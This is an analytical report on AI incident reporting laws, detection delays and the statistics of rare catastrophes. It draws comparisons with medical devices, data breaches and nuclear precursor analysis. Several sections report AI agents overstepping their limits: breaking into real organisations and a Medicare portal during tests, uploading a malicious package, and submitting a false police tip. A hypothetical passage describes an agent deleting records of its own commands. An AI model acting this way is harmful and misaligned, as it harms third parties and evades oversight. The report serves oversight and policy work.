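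The mix of reports can help an authority interpret a rise in their number. If reports of minor events increase while deaths, which are harder to hide, stay level, staff have probably become more willing to report. If both increase, the danger itself may have grown.

Penalties can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on what they punish. In a hypothetical example, a company pays $100,000 for each incident it reports and $1 million if the authority catches it hiding one. If the chance of being caught is 5%, hiding an incident costs $50,000 on average, half as much as reporting it. Raising the fine for reported incidents would strengthen the incentive to hide them. If the chance of being caught rises to 20%, hiding an incident costs $200,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper. The authority could also stop fining companies for incidents they report promptly, while keeping the penalty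 for concealment.

Some evidence from medical devices suggests that penalties for concealment increase reporting. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that scandals over unreported device problems led to changes that allowed criminal penalties against manufacturers. Soon afterwards, the agency was receiving thousands of reports a month. This is one official's recollection, and other things may have changed at the same time. The volume of reports also led the FDA to create the exemptions, so a regulator that gets more reports needs enough staff to read them.

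### Audits, insiders and independent records

A penalty for concealment deters little unless someone is likely to find out. When GAO examined the audits of American workplace injury records, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was auditing about 250 of roughly 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries each year, according to Reliable Plant's *Enhancing OSHA audit process could improve data accuracy*. At that rate, an average site could expect an audit once in 520 years, so an individual employer had little reason to fear one. The sample was meant to measure the accuracy of the data.

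OSHA did not always require its inspectors to interview workers, although workers were the only source of information independent of the employer. Inspectors also checked the records two years after the incidents, when many workers had left. The BD case suggests that an inspection can reveal far more if it leads someone to search the underlying records.

Employees can reveal what an audit misses, but only if they are willing to speak. Several people at Uber knew about the 2016 theft, and none of them told the FTC. Laws that protect whistleblowers, such as SB 53, reduce the risk of speaking out, but employees may still stay silent out of loyalty to colleagues or fear for their careers. GAO's survey of health providers avoided part of this problem by approaching people directly instead of waiting for them to come forward.

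Comparing reports with records that the organisation does not control can expose gaps without anyone's cooperation, as the comparison of injury records in six American states did. Kwazneski similarly compared the empty database with what surgeons remembered. Neither method can show whether a report is missing because of deceit, an exemption or an oversight. To establish that, an investigator has to find out what the organisation knew and when, which took a criminal trial in Uber's case.

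### Where the AI laws leave room

The new AI laws leave companies a lot to interpret, though nobody appears to have shown publicly that an AI developer has manipulated its incident count. In California, disputes may begin over the word "deceptive". Arnold and Llerena call deception notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. If an agent deleted the record of its own commands, one developer might call this deception because it kept the company from seeing what the agent had done, while another might conclude that the agent was freeing disk space. Both could be sincere, as both sides may be in the dispute over whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. If each company gave the authority a list of the borderline events it had decided not to report, the authority could at least see how companies were interpreting the rules.

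SB 53 also requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which raises the question of what baseline to use. A developer whose models had deceived it ten times could argue that the eleventh case revealed nothing new. The FDA accepted a similar argument when it exempted well-known device problems, and the public record then no longer showed how often they happened. Companies will also rate the seriousness of the same event differently because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the AI industry has no standard way of classifying incidents.

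In Europe, companies are more likely to argue about causation, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads "directly or indirectly" to a harm. If a man kills himself after long conversations with a chatbot, its provider could attribute the death to his illness, much as Medtronic attributed a death to a stroke. Under American device law, a manufacturer must report even if its product only "may have" contributed to the harm.

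A study of delays like that of Everhart and colleagues may be impossible in California, because SB 53 does not require reports to give the date of discovery.

The deadline under SB 53 starts when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments. If a duty to report arises only from an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company benefits from doing them badly or skipping them. A penalty for concealment does not help, because a company cannot conceal an incident it has not discovered. Legislators could require a minimum level of monitoring, or start the deadline when a reasonably careful company would have discovered the incident.

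If Anthropic had not reviewed its old tests, it would have had no break-ins to disclose. It also would not have missed a reporting deadline if the duty to report begins only when an incident is discovered.

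## How long do incidents go unnoticed or unreported?

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of three break-ins by Anthropic's models to April. The company began reviewing its old tests on 23 July and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. On 27 July it notified the organisations its models had broken into, though it had reached only two of them when it published its account on 30 July.

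The earliest break-in went undetected for about three months. Anthropic reported it to the European Commission within days of discovering it, before the public heard.

### Why deadlines cover only part of the delay

Reporting deadlines, including those in California and the EU, usually start when a company learns of an incident. A developer could therefore discover a 1 January incident on 1 December, report it on 16 December, 349 days after it happened, and still meet California's 15-day deadline.

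Some laws also limit how long a company may spend deciding what happened. Australian organisations have 30 days to assess a suspected data breach. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, an internal audit in 2023 found that Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance system, was missing that deadline. New York's 72 hours start only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so a slow investigation could delay a report for much longer.

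### Two more AI cases

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending as part of a test. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. On 18 June, US time, it broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

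TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the incident. By then the company was searching billions of old test and training runs, a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It emailed Services Australia 30 days later, on 10 September. OpenAI said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. SB 53 allows 15 days, half as long, for the incidents it covers.

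OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

The government added delays of its own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public. Government staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI both for its delay in reporting and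 for using a public mailbox.

The Philadelphia case involved a much less capable model and no break-in. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited steps such as logging in but did not mention submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

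Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them, and that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police had the tip for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had written it.

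| Case | Incident | Developer discovered it | Developer told those affected | Detection lag | Time from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest break-in | April | 24 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 54 days | 30 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

In all three cases the developer took longer to discover the incident than to tell anyone. The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", and detection took 72 of the 81 days. If OpenAI and Anthropic had sent notices on the day they discovered the incidents, Australia would still have waited 54 days and Philadelphia 72.

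American officials have so far focused on notification. Anthropic published its report on the Philadelphia tip and similar incidents on 9 October. The same day, the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. But a duty to notify would not have made Anthropic search its logs any earlier.

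### Why nobody noticed sooner

In four test runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning. Anyone who read those transcripts in the spring could have found the problem, and Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

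After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six that had led to break-ins. The search covered cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, so it was unlikely to find the Philadelphia tip, which came from another kind of test five days before the review began. A review can help find the failures it is designed to detect sooner, while others remain undiscovered for months.

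Neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automated security removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic did not know until July that its model was responsible.

Victims of ordinary hacking often find out sooner. The security company Mandiant reported a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The comparison is rough because ransomware gangs contact their victims to demand payment, while an AI agent that copies a few files to answer a test question has no reason to. The median also excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered yet.

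### Vioxx and harms that look ordinary

Searching the logs works when a single record shows that something went wrong, but some harms are visible only in a comparison between groups. The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, increased the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers for arthritis, so one patient's heart attack would not show that the drug had caused it.

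An invented example shows why case reports are poor at revealing such a harm. Suppose that a million people take a drug for a year, that 1% of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and that the drug raises this to 1.5%. The drug then causes 5,000 extra heart attacks. A doctor with 200 patients on the drug would expect three heart attacks instead of two. But even if the drug were harmless, about a third of such doctors would see three or more by chance. Doctors could not tell which heart attacks the drug had caused, so few would have reason to report one.

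A trial can detect the difference because it has a comparison group. If 10,000 people took the drug and 10,000 took a placebo, researchers would expect about 150 heart attacks in the drug group and 100 in the placebo group, a gap that would rarely occur by chance.

Even a trial may not settle whether a drug causes harm if the comparison is ambiguous. In 2000 a large trial found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. A later trial, run mainly to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, compared it with a placebo and found roughly twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes among people taking Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Part of the five years before the withdrawal was therefore spent arguing about evidence that researchers already had.

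AI could cause harm that is hard to see in any single case. Suppose a coding assistant made security flaws 20% more common in the software its users wrote. Programmers have always made such mistakes, so each flaw would look ordinary, and the assistant's developer could read every log without noticing the increase. To detect it, someone would have to compare the code with similar code written without the assistant.

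### How growth hides recent incidents

Delay distorts a count of incidents more when incidents are increasing, because a larger share of them is recent. If incidents double every four months, half of all incidents to date happened in the last four months, and many of those will not have been reported to the authority yet.

To calculate the effect, suppose that incidents grow at a constant rate *g* and that every incident is eventually reported. The total lag, from the event to the authority's receipt of the report, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/*m*. This means that an unreported incident has the same chance of reaching the authority next month however long it has already waited. An incident of age *a* has then been reported with probability 1 − e^(−ma). Under steady growth, the ages of all incidents so far have density g·e^(−ga), so young incidents are the most common. Averaging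 the probability over all ages gives the share reported:

∫₀^∞ g·e^(−ga) × (1 − e^(−ma)) da = 1 − g/(m + g) = m/(m + g)

A doubling time of four months means g = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.173 a month. With a mean lag of three months, m is 0.333 and the share is 0.333 / 0.506, or 66%. The table compares this with slower growth. Both growth rates are assumptions, because public counts of AI incidents are too unreliable to estimate one from.

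| Mean total lag | Share reported if incidents double every 4 months | Share reported if incidents double every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 95% |
| 3 months | 66% | 85% |
| 6 months | 49% | 74% |
| 12 months | 32% | 59% |

The Medicare and Philadelphia cases each took a little under three months in total, which would put them near the second row. But the average for all incidents is probably longer, because these are cases that somebody found.

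If the mean lag were 12 months and incidents doubled every four months, the authority's total would always match the true total from about six and a half months earlier. Reports would also double every four months, so the authority would still see the right growth rate. A change in the lag would mislead it more. If companies suddenly cut the mean lag from 12 months to three, monthly reports would at first quadruple as they worked through the backlog, then settle at about twice the number that slower reporting would have produced. A similar effect may explain part of the rush of disclosures in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both searching old runs.

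### Correcting for late reports

Statisticians can estimate how many reports have yet to arrive. Epidemiologists do this for recent infections, and insurers do it for accidents not yet claimed. They use older events to learn how quickly reports usually come in, then scale up the recent counts. Suppose that 28% of AI incident reports normally reach an authority within a month of the incident. If the authority has 14 reports of incidents from one week a month ago, it would estimate that it will eventually receive 14 / 0.28, or 50, reports for that week.

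The estimate assumes that companies still report at the old speed. If they had sped up and now reported half of all incidents within a month, the true total would be 28, and the authority would have overestimated it by almost 80%. The method also works poorly when there are few reports. An authority that received none in a week would estimate zero incidents, because multiplying zero by the correction gives zero.

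The authority also shouldn't estimate the usual reporting delay from recent incidents, because slower reports may not have arrived yet. At the end of September, every July incident it knows about must have been reported within three months, so the average delay for those incidents would be too short. Using only older incidents avoids this bias, but an AI incident from two years ago probably involved different models and monitoring.

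California's office could attempt such a correction, because its form has a field for the date of the incident and the office knows when each report arrives. But the method cannot account for incidents that nobody ever reports, such as the extra flaws from the coding assistant.

The record for past months is still changing. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so incidents from that winter may not appear in any count until a year or more after they happened.

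## Can a record of smaller incidents show how likely a catastrophe is?

Even if companies reported every incident immediately, almost all the reports an authority received would describe limited harm. No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe by SB 53's standard of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Officials must therefore estimate the likelihood of such an event from how long AI systems have run without one and how severe the smaller incidents have been.

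### What a record without catastrophes proves

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in one run of an AI agent. The chance that n independent runs all end without one is (1 − p)^n. A fairly dangerous agent could complete many runs by luck, so statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%, the limit is the value of p that solves this equation:

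(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n the solution is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 runs without a catastrophe, the chance of one is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% per run. The true chance may be far lower or even zero.

The bound is of little use for predicting what happens if people keep using the agent as much as before. If p were at the upper bound, another n runs would produce three catastrophes on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A developer would need 300 million clean runs before it could be 95% confident that the next million carried at most a 1% chance of catastrophe.

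*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. Its benchmark was the American rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in the engineering press. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

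In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. By the 3/n formula, 10 million miles without a death would be compatible with a rate of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, so developers could not do it through test-driving alone before selling the cars.

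A safety researcher objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineering mailing list, that this approach considers only a car's mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and safe driving adds to whatever confidence those precautions justify. The researcher's group has also tried to allow for later changes to the car or its use. But the researcher still finds strong claims hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

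AI developers change their products more than carmakers do. If an old model completed a million runs without a catastrophe and its successor has completed 10,000, pooling the two gives an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the chance of a catastrophe per run. For the new model alone, the bound is 3 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Pooling is justified only if the new model is at least as safe as the old one, which is what the developer is trying to find out. A more capable model may succeed at dangerous tasks that its predecessor could not do.

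Runs of a single model may not be independent. Of the six test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real organisations, four were attacks by the same model on the same company, so the six runs count as fewer than six independent failures. Similarly, a thousand incident-free runs of one test are weaker evidence of safety than incident-free runs of a thousand different tasks.

### How much harm lies beyond the largest incident

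The sizes of smaller incidents could help show how likely a catastrophe is if they followed a pattern that continued up to catastrophes. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) warn in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* against comparing epidemics with harms such as falls from ladders. One fall cannot kill thousands of people, so past falls are a good guide to future ones. Epidemics have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events can account for much of the total harm.

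The simplest model of heavy-tailed harm is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest incident does 1 unit of harm, the chance that an incident exceeds x units is x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Extreme incidents are more common when the index is lower. Incidents above 100 units are a hundred times rarer than incidents above 10 if the index is 2, but only ten times rarer if it is 1.

The model can estimate how much of the expected harm lies beyond a record of n incidents. The largest incident in the record will typically be near the size K that one incident in n exceeds. Thus n × K^(−a) = 1, which gives K = n^(1/a). To find the share of expected harm that comes from incidents larger than K, multiply each size by its probability density, add up the results above K, and divide by the total:

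∫ₖ^∞ x · a·x^(−a−1) dx ÷ ∫₁^∞ x · a·x^(−a−1) dx = K^(1−a)

The formula works only if the index is greater than 1, because otherwise the total is infinite.

| Tail index | Typical largest of 1,000 incidents | Share of expected harm above it | Same share with 10,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 534 units | 53% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 100 units | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 32 units | 3% | 1% |

With a tail index of 2, a thousand incidents give a fairly good estimate of the average harm. With a tail index of 1.1, more than half of the expected harm comes from incidents larger than any the record is likely to contain. Collecting ten times as many reports would reduce that share only to 43%, and reducing it to 10% would take 100 billion reports.

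### Wars, epidemics, nuclear accidents and data breaches

Researchers have estimated tail indexes for several kinds of real harm. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers wars that killed at least 3,000 people. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers nuclear accidents that killed someone or did at least $50,000 in damage. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) gave an early estimate for stolen and lost personal records, and *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) updated it for breaches of more than 50,000 records.

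| Harm | Events collected | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in wars, AD 1–2015 | 565 | 0.67 |
| Deaths in epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | 72 | 0.62 |
| Damage from nuclear accidents | 174 | 0.55 (after 1980) |
| Records lost in breaches, 2000–2008 | 956 | 0.7 |
| Records lost in large breaches, 2007–2015 | 619 | 0.57, falling to 0.37 |

All of these estimates are below 1, so a pure Pareto distribution would have no finite average. In practice, the recorded average tends to jump whenever a new extreme event occurs. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 nuclear accidents. Even a complete record in 2010 would have contained less than half of today's total damage.

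Small events contribute very little to total losses. In the later study, breaches of more than 50,000 records made up less than 10% of all breaches but more than 99% of the lost records. An authority could receive thousands of accurate reports of smaller breaches and still know almost nothing about how many records criminals would steal in the next decade.

A long quiet period is also weak evidence of safety. In the war data, conflicts that killed more than five million people were an average of 93 years apart. If such wars began at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years passing without one would be about 52%. Cirillo and Taleb therefore reject the claim that the decades since the Second World War prove that the world has become more peaceful, but they add that the data do not prove the opposite.

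Missing reports distort a tail index less than they distort a count, as long as the largest events are recorded. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger wars, the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of their trials. It rose above 1 only when most of the removed wars were among the very largest, such as the two world wars.

### Can harm be unlimited?

No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by transforming the data before they fit a curve. If L is the smallest event they consider and H is the world population, they replace each death toll y with

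L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))

The transformation barely changes ordinary death tolls but stretches those near H towards infinity. Fitting a distribution with no upper limit to the transformed numbers, then converting it back, gives a finite average.

For wars that would have killed more than 145,000 people if scaled to today's population, this method gives an average of 36.9 million deaths, compared with 17.7 million in the record. Increasing the limit from 7.2 billion people to 9 billion raises the average only to 40.4 million. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimate an average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the record. Someone who relied on past averages would therefore underestimate both dangers.

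The limit on how much damage an accident can do matters more when it is unknown. Wheatley and colleagues calculated that nuclear accidents would cost an average of about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima was roughly the worst possible, and about $5.5 billion if the worst accident could do ten times as much damage. They found no sign in the data that accident damage had reached a maximum, and they note that making a city such as New York uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

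Researchers can try to estimate the largest possible incident from the data, but the estimate may be badly wrong. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the largest possible data breach in 2015 was about 200 million records. They warned that this might be too low, since Facebook alone had 1.4 billion users. In 2017, Yahoo announced that a theft in 2013 had affected all three billion of its accounts, 15 times the estimated maximum. The theft was not yet public when the researchers made their estimate.

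An AI incident could in theory harm everyone alive, so the world population is a correct but uninformative upper limit on the number of people one incident could harm. Setting a tighter limit would require knowing what the systems can do and what they control, and both change as companies put the systems to new uses.

### Disputes over the shape of the tail

Some statisticians doubt that a Pareto distribution is the right model. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the 72 epidemics using a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. This distribution allows for enormous events but has a finite average. The log-normal distribution fitted the whole record better than a Pareto tail, which was adequate only for the 21 largest epidemics. The estimated tail index also rose as Corral excluded more of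 the smaller epidemics, so the data do not support a single value.

The original estimate of the tail index was imprecise anyway, because it relied on only about 25 epidemics. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 1.7, so it doesn't establish whether the index is below 1.

The log-normal distribution differs in theory from the other curve, but it also implies that the average death toll of past epidemics is too low. With Corral's fitted values, the average epidemic would kill about 25 million people, around five times the average in the record. More than half of that figure would come from impossible epidemics that killed more people than are alive, so this model needs a limit too.

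Researchers disagree about data breaches as well. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches and found that only the log-normal was consistent with the sizes, though it fitted the very largest breaches less well. They note that the tail of their log-normal looks the same as the Pareto tail that Maillart and Sornette found. They also found no increase in the size of breaches over ten years, even among those of at least 500,000 records, whereas Wheatley and colleagues found that large breaches were growing. This may be partly because Wheatley and colleagues included other countries.

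Even if everyone agreed on the Pareto distribution, a small error in the index would greatly change the estimated risk of a catastrophe. In an invented example, an authority has 50 reports of AI incidents that each did at least $1 million in damage, and it estimates an index of 1.5. The standard error is about 1.5 / √50, or 0.21, so the 95% range runs from 1.08 to 1.92. Across that range, the share of such incidents that would do more than $1 billion in damage falls from one in 1,800 to one in 560,000. If 100 of these incidents happened each year, the data would be compatible with a billion-dollar disaster every 18 years on average, or every 5,600 years.

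Heavy tails also make trends hard to recognise. Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches from a model that did not change over time. The number of lost records still rose nearly fourfold or more from one year to the next 17.6% of the time. A law that added binding duties whenever annual harm nearly quadrupled would therefore add them about one year in six even if the underlying danger had not increased. Averaging over several years would reduce these false alarms but delay the response to a real increase.

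### Catastrophes with a different cause

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events near or beyond the largest on record. It is useful when the extreme events come from the same process as the recorded ones. Under fairly general conditions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, whatever the distribution of ordinary events. Analysts can therefore use the largest recorded events to estimate how often even larger ones will occur.

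The Netherlands used this method to decide how high to build its sea dykes. Engineers used records of past maximum sea levels to estimate how much higher the water might rise. This extrapolation was reasonable because the same sea and the same kinds of storm produce both ordinary high water and rare floods. In *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo also recommends the method for prudent forecasts about war, though with many caveats.

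Suppose that AI agents complete 10 million runs and cause 1,000 incidents of deleted files or broken software. If the damage follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 and a minimum of one unit of harm, the chance that any given incident exceeds 10,000 units is one in a million. The chance per run is then one in 10 billion. No such extrapolation can estimate the risk from a process that has caused no recorded incidents.

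In the 10 million runs, no agent has helped someone make a dangerous virus. Reports of deleted files provide no information about how often this would happen or how many people it would kill. The only statistical evidence is the absence of cases so far, from which the 3/n formula gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million runs. That bound is 3,000 times the risk calculated from the smaller incidents, and another thousand reports of deleted files would not lower it. Laboratory tests of the model's knowledge of viruses would be much better evidence.

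Sometimes a familiar kind of accident develops differently once it passes a certain point. Sornette and other researchers call the resulting extreme events "dragon-kings". In the nuclear study, Wheatley and colleagues scored the 15 largest radiation releases on a scale where each point means ten times as much radiation. Eleven scored no more than about 5, while Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and Kyshtym, a Soviet accident, scored between 7 and 8. The researchers fitted a curve without using the exact sizes of those four, and it implies that only about one of the 15 should have scored 7 or more. They suggest that accidents above a certain level can become uncontrollable as one failure causes another.

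The evidence for this explanation is limited. The cluster of four was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but similar tests on the financial damage gave p-values of around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings, but notes that its tests have less power when applied to the 20 largest events. If the explanation is right, someone who had seen only the smaller releases would have underestimated the danger, because the sizes of those releases did not show the point at which an accident would get out of control.

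### Do small incidents reveal weak safeguards?

A supporter of incident reporting could reply that an authority doesn't need to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Frequent small failures show that safeguards are weak, and strengthening the safeguards should prevent some large failures too. This is true if small and large failures have the same cause and luck mainly determines how severe a failure becomes.

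Data breaches provide some support for the reply. Maillart and Sornette compared the sizes of breaches with the sizes of the organisations that suffered them. They inferred that once criminals have broken into an organisation, stealing many records takes little more effort than stealing a few. A small theft would then point to almost the same weakness as a large one, and better protection against break-ins would reduce both.

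Later work on breaches gives reasons for caution. Wheatley and colleagues found that large organisations suffer many small breaches as well as the biggest ones, possibly because their divisions have separate computer systems. If so, a small theft may show both that the outer defences failed and that the separation between systems worked. Edwards and colleagues found that large breaches followed a different pattern over time from breaches in general. They suggest the two may have different causes, though large breaches may be too rare to tell.

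Nuclear power is a harder test because the industry learned from its accidents. After a 1957 fire at Windscale in Britain, designers adopted the principle of using several barriers to prevent the release of radiation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plants introduced realistic control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Wheatley and colleagues found that the accident rate per reactor fell between the 1970s and Chernobyl in 1986, then stayed roughly stable at a lower level. Among accidents that cost more than $20 million, the median damage fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

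But the worst accidents became more extreme even as moderate ones became less common, and the changes made after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did not prevent Fukushima. The researchers suggest that safety measures that suppress small failures may make large ones worse, but their data cannot establish this. Companies may also have reported more small accidents after 1980, and the evidence that the worst accidents became more extreme depends heavily on a few disasters. Still, the fall in frequency and median damage clearly did not show that the danger of a catastrophe had gone.

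Halving the number of incidents halves the number of catastrophes if the distribution of harm stays the same. But if the tail index also fell from 1.5 to 1.2, making severe incidents a larger share of the total, incidents at least a thousand times the minimum size would become about four times as common, even though an authority would receive half as many reports.

For AI, the reply is strongest where the amount of harm depends on what a system happens to reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face might have reached a hospital or a power company instead. A fix that kept them inside the test environment would help in all of these cases, but it would not stop a chatbot from giving someone instructions for making a weapon. An authority therefore needs to know which safeguards failed in an incident and which kept it small. Precursor analysis is meant to find this out.

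## Can near misses give warning before a catastrophe?

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close reported failures at nuclear plants came to damaging a reactor's core, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, has happened too rarely for the NRC to estimate the risk by counting past cases. The NRC instead looks for precursors, events that complete part of a known sequence leading to a severe accident, and calculates how likely the rest of the sequence was.

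### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

Companies that run nuclear plants must report certain failures to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a national laboratory in Idaho reads 100 to 200 of these reports a year and discards about 85%. The laboratory keeps reports of events such as a reactor losing its outside electricity supply, or of a safety system that could not have done its job.

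An analyst then checks whether other equipment at the plant was out of service at the same time, because two faults that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together. If a quick estimate doesn't rule the event out, the analyst enters it into a computer model of that plant, which contains sequences of failures that could lead to core damage. The analyst sets whatever failed to "failed" and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failing.

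In a hypothetical example, a reactor loses its outside electricity. The core is damaged only if both emergency generators fail and the crew then fails to restore power in time. Each generator has a 1% chance of failing, and the crew has a 10% chance. The probability of core damage, given the loss of electricity, is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. If one generator is already broken, the probability rises to 1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Neither event harms anyone, but core damage is a hundred times more likely in the second.

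Analysts can also estimate how much risk a fault added even if no emergency occurred. Suppose a nuclear plant's backup generator was broken for three months, and the chance of losing outside electricity in that time was 0.5%. If the probability of core damage after losing outside electricity is 0.001 with the generator broken and 0.00001 with it working, the fault added 0.005 × (0.001 − 0.00001), or about five in a million, to the probability of core damage.

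NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the threshold for a precursor at one in a million, for an "important" precursor at one in 10,000 and for a "significant" one at one in 1,000. The lowest threshold can be higher for an event that shuts a reactor down. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 scored six in a million, so it did not meet that plant's precursor threshold of 18 in a million for such events.

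NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 failure reports, of which 24 needed further analysis. NRC identified ten precursors for 2024, including one it found through an inspection because the plant had not filed a report. The total for 2015 to 2024 was 74, the lowest of any ten-year period in the programme, with no significant trend.

The NRC takes the lack of an upward trend in precursors as a sign that plants are managing risk effectively. The count is weak evidence of that because precursors differ widely in risk. Two important precursors, both losses of outside electricity, account for about 65% of the decade's total risk from precursors, and the other 72 account for the rest. If there had been 20 fewer minor precursors and one more important one, the count would have been lower even though the risk was higher.

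The scores also depend on what the models include. Most models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those dangers separately. Yet one of the highest scores on NRC's list, a 40% probability of core damage, is for a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to electrical cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency cooling systems.

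### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising, took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and turned off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

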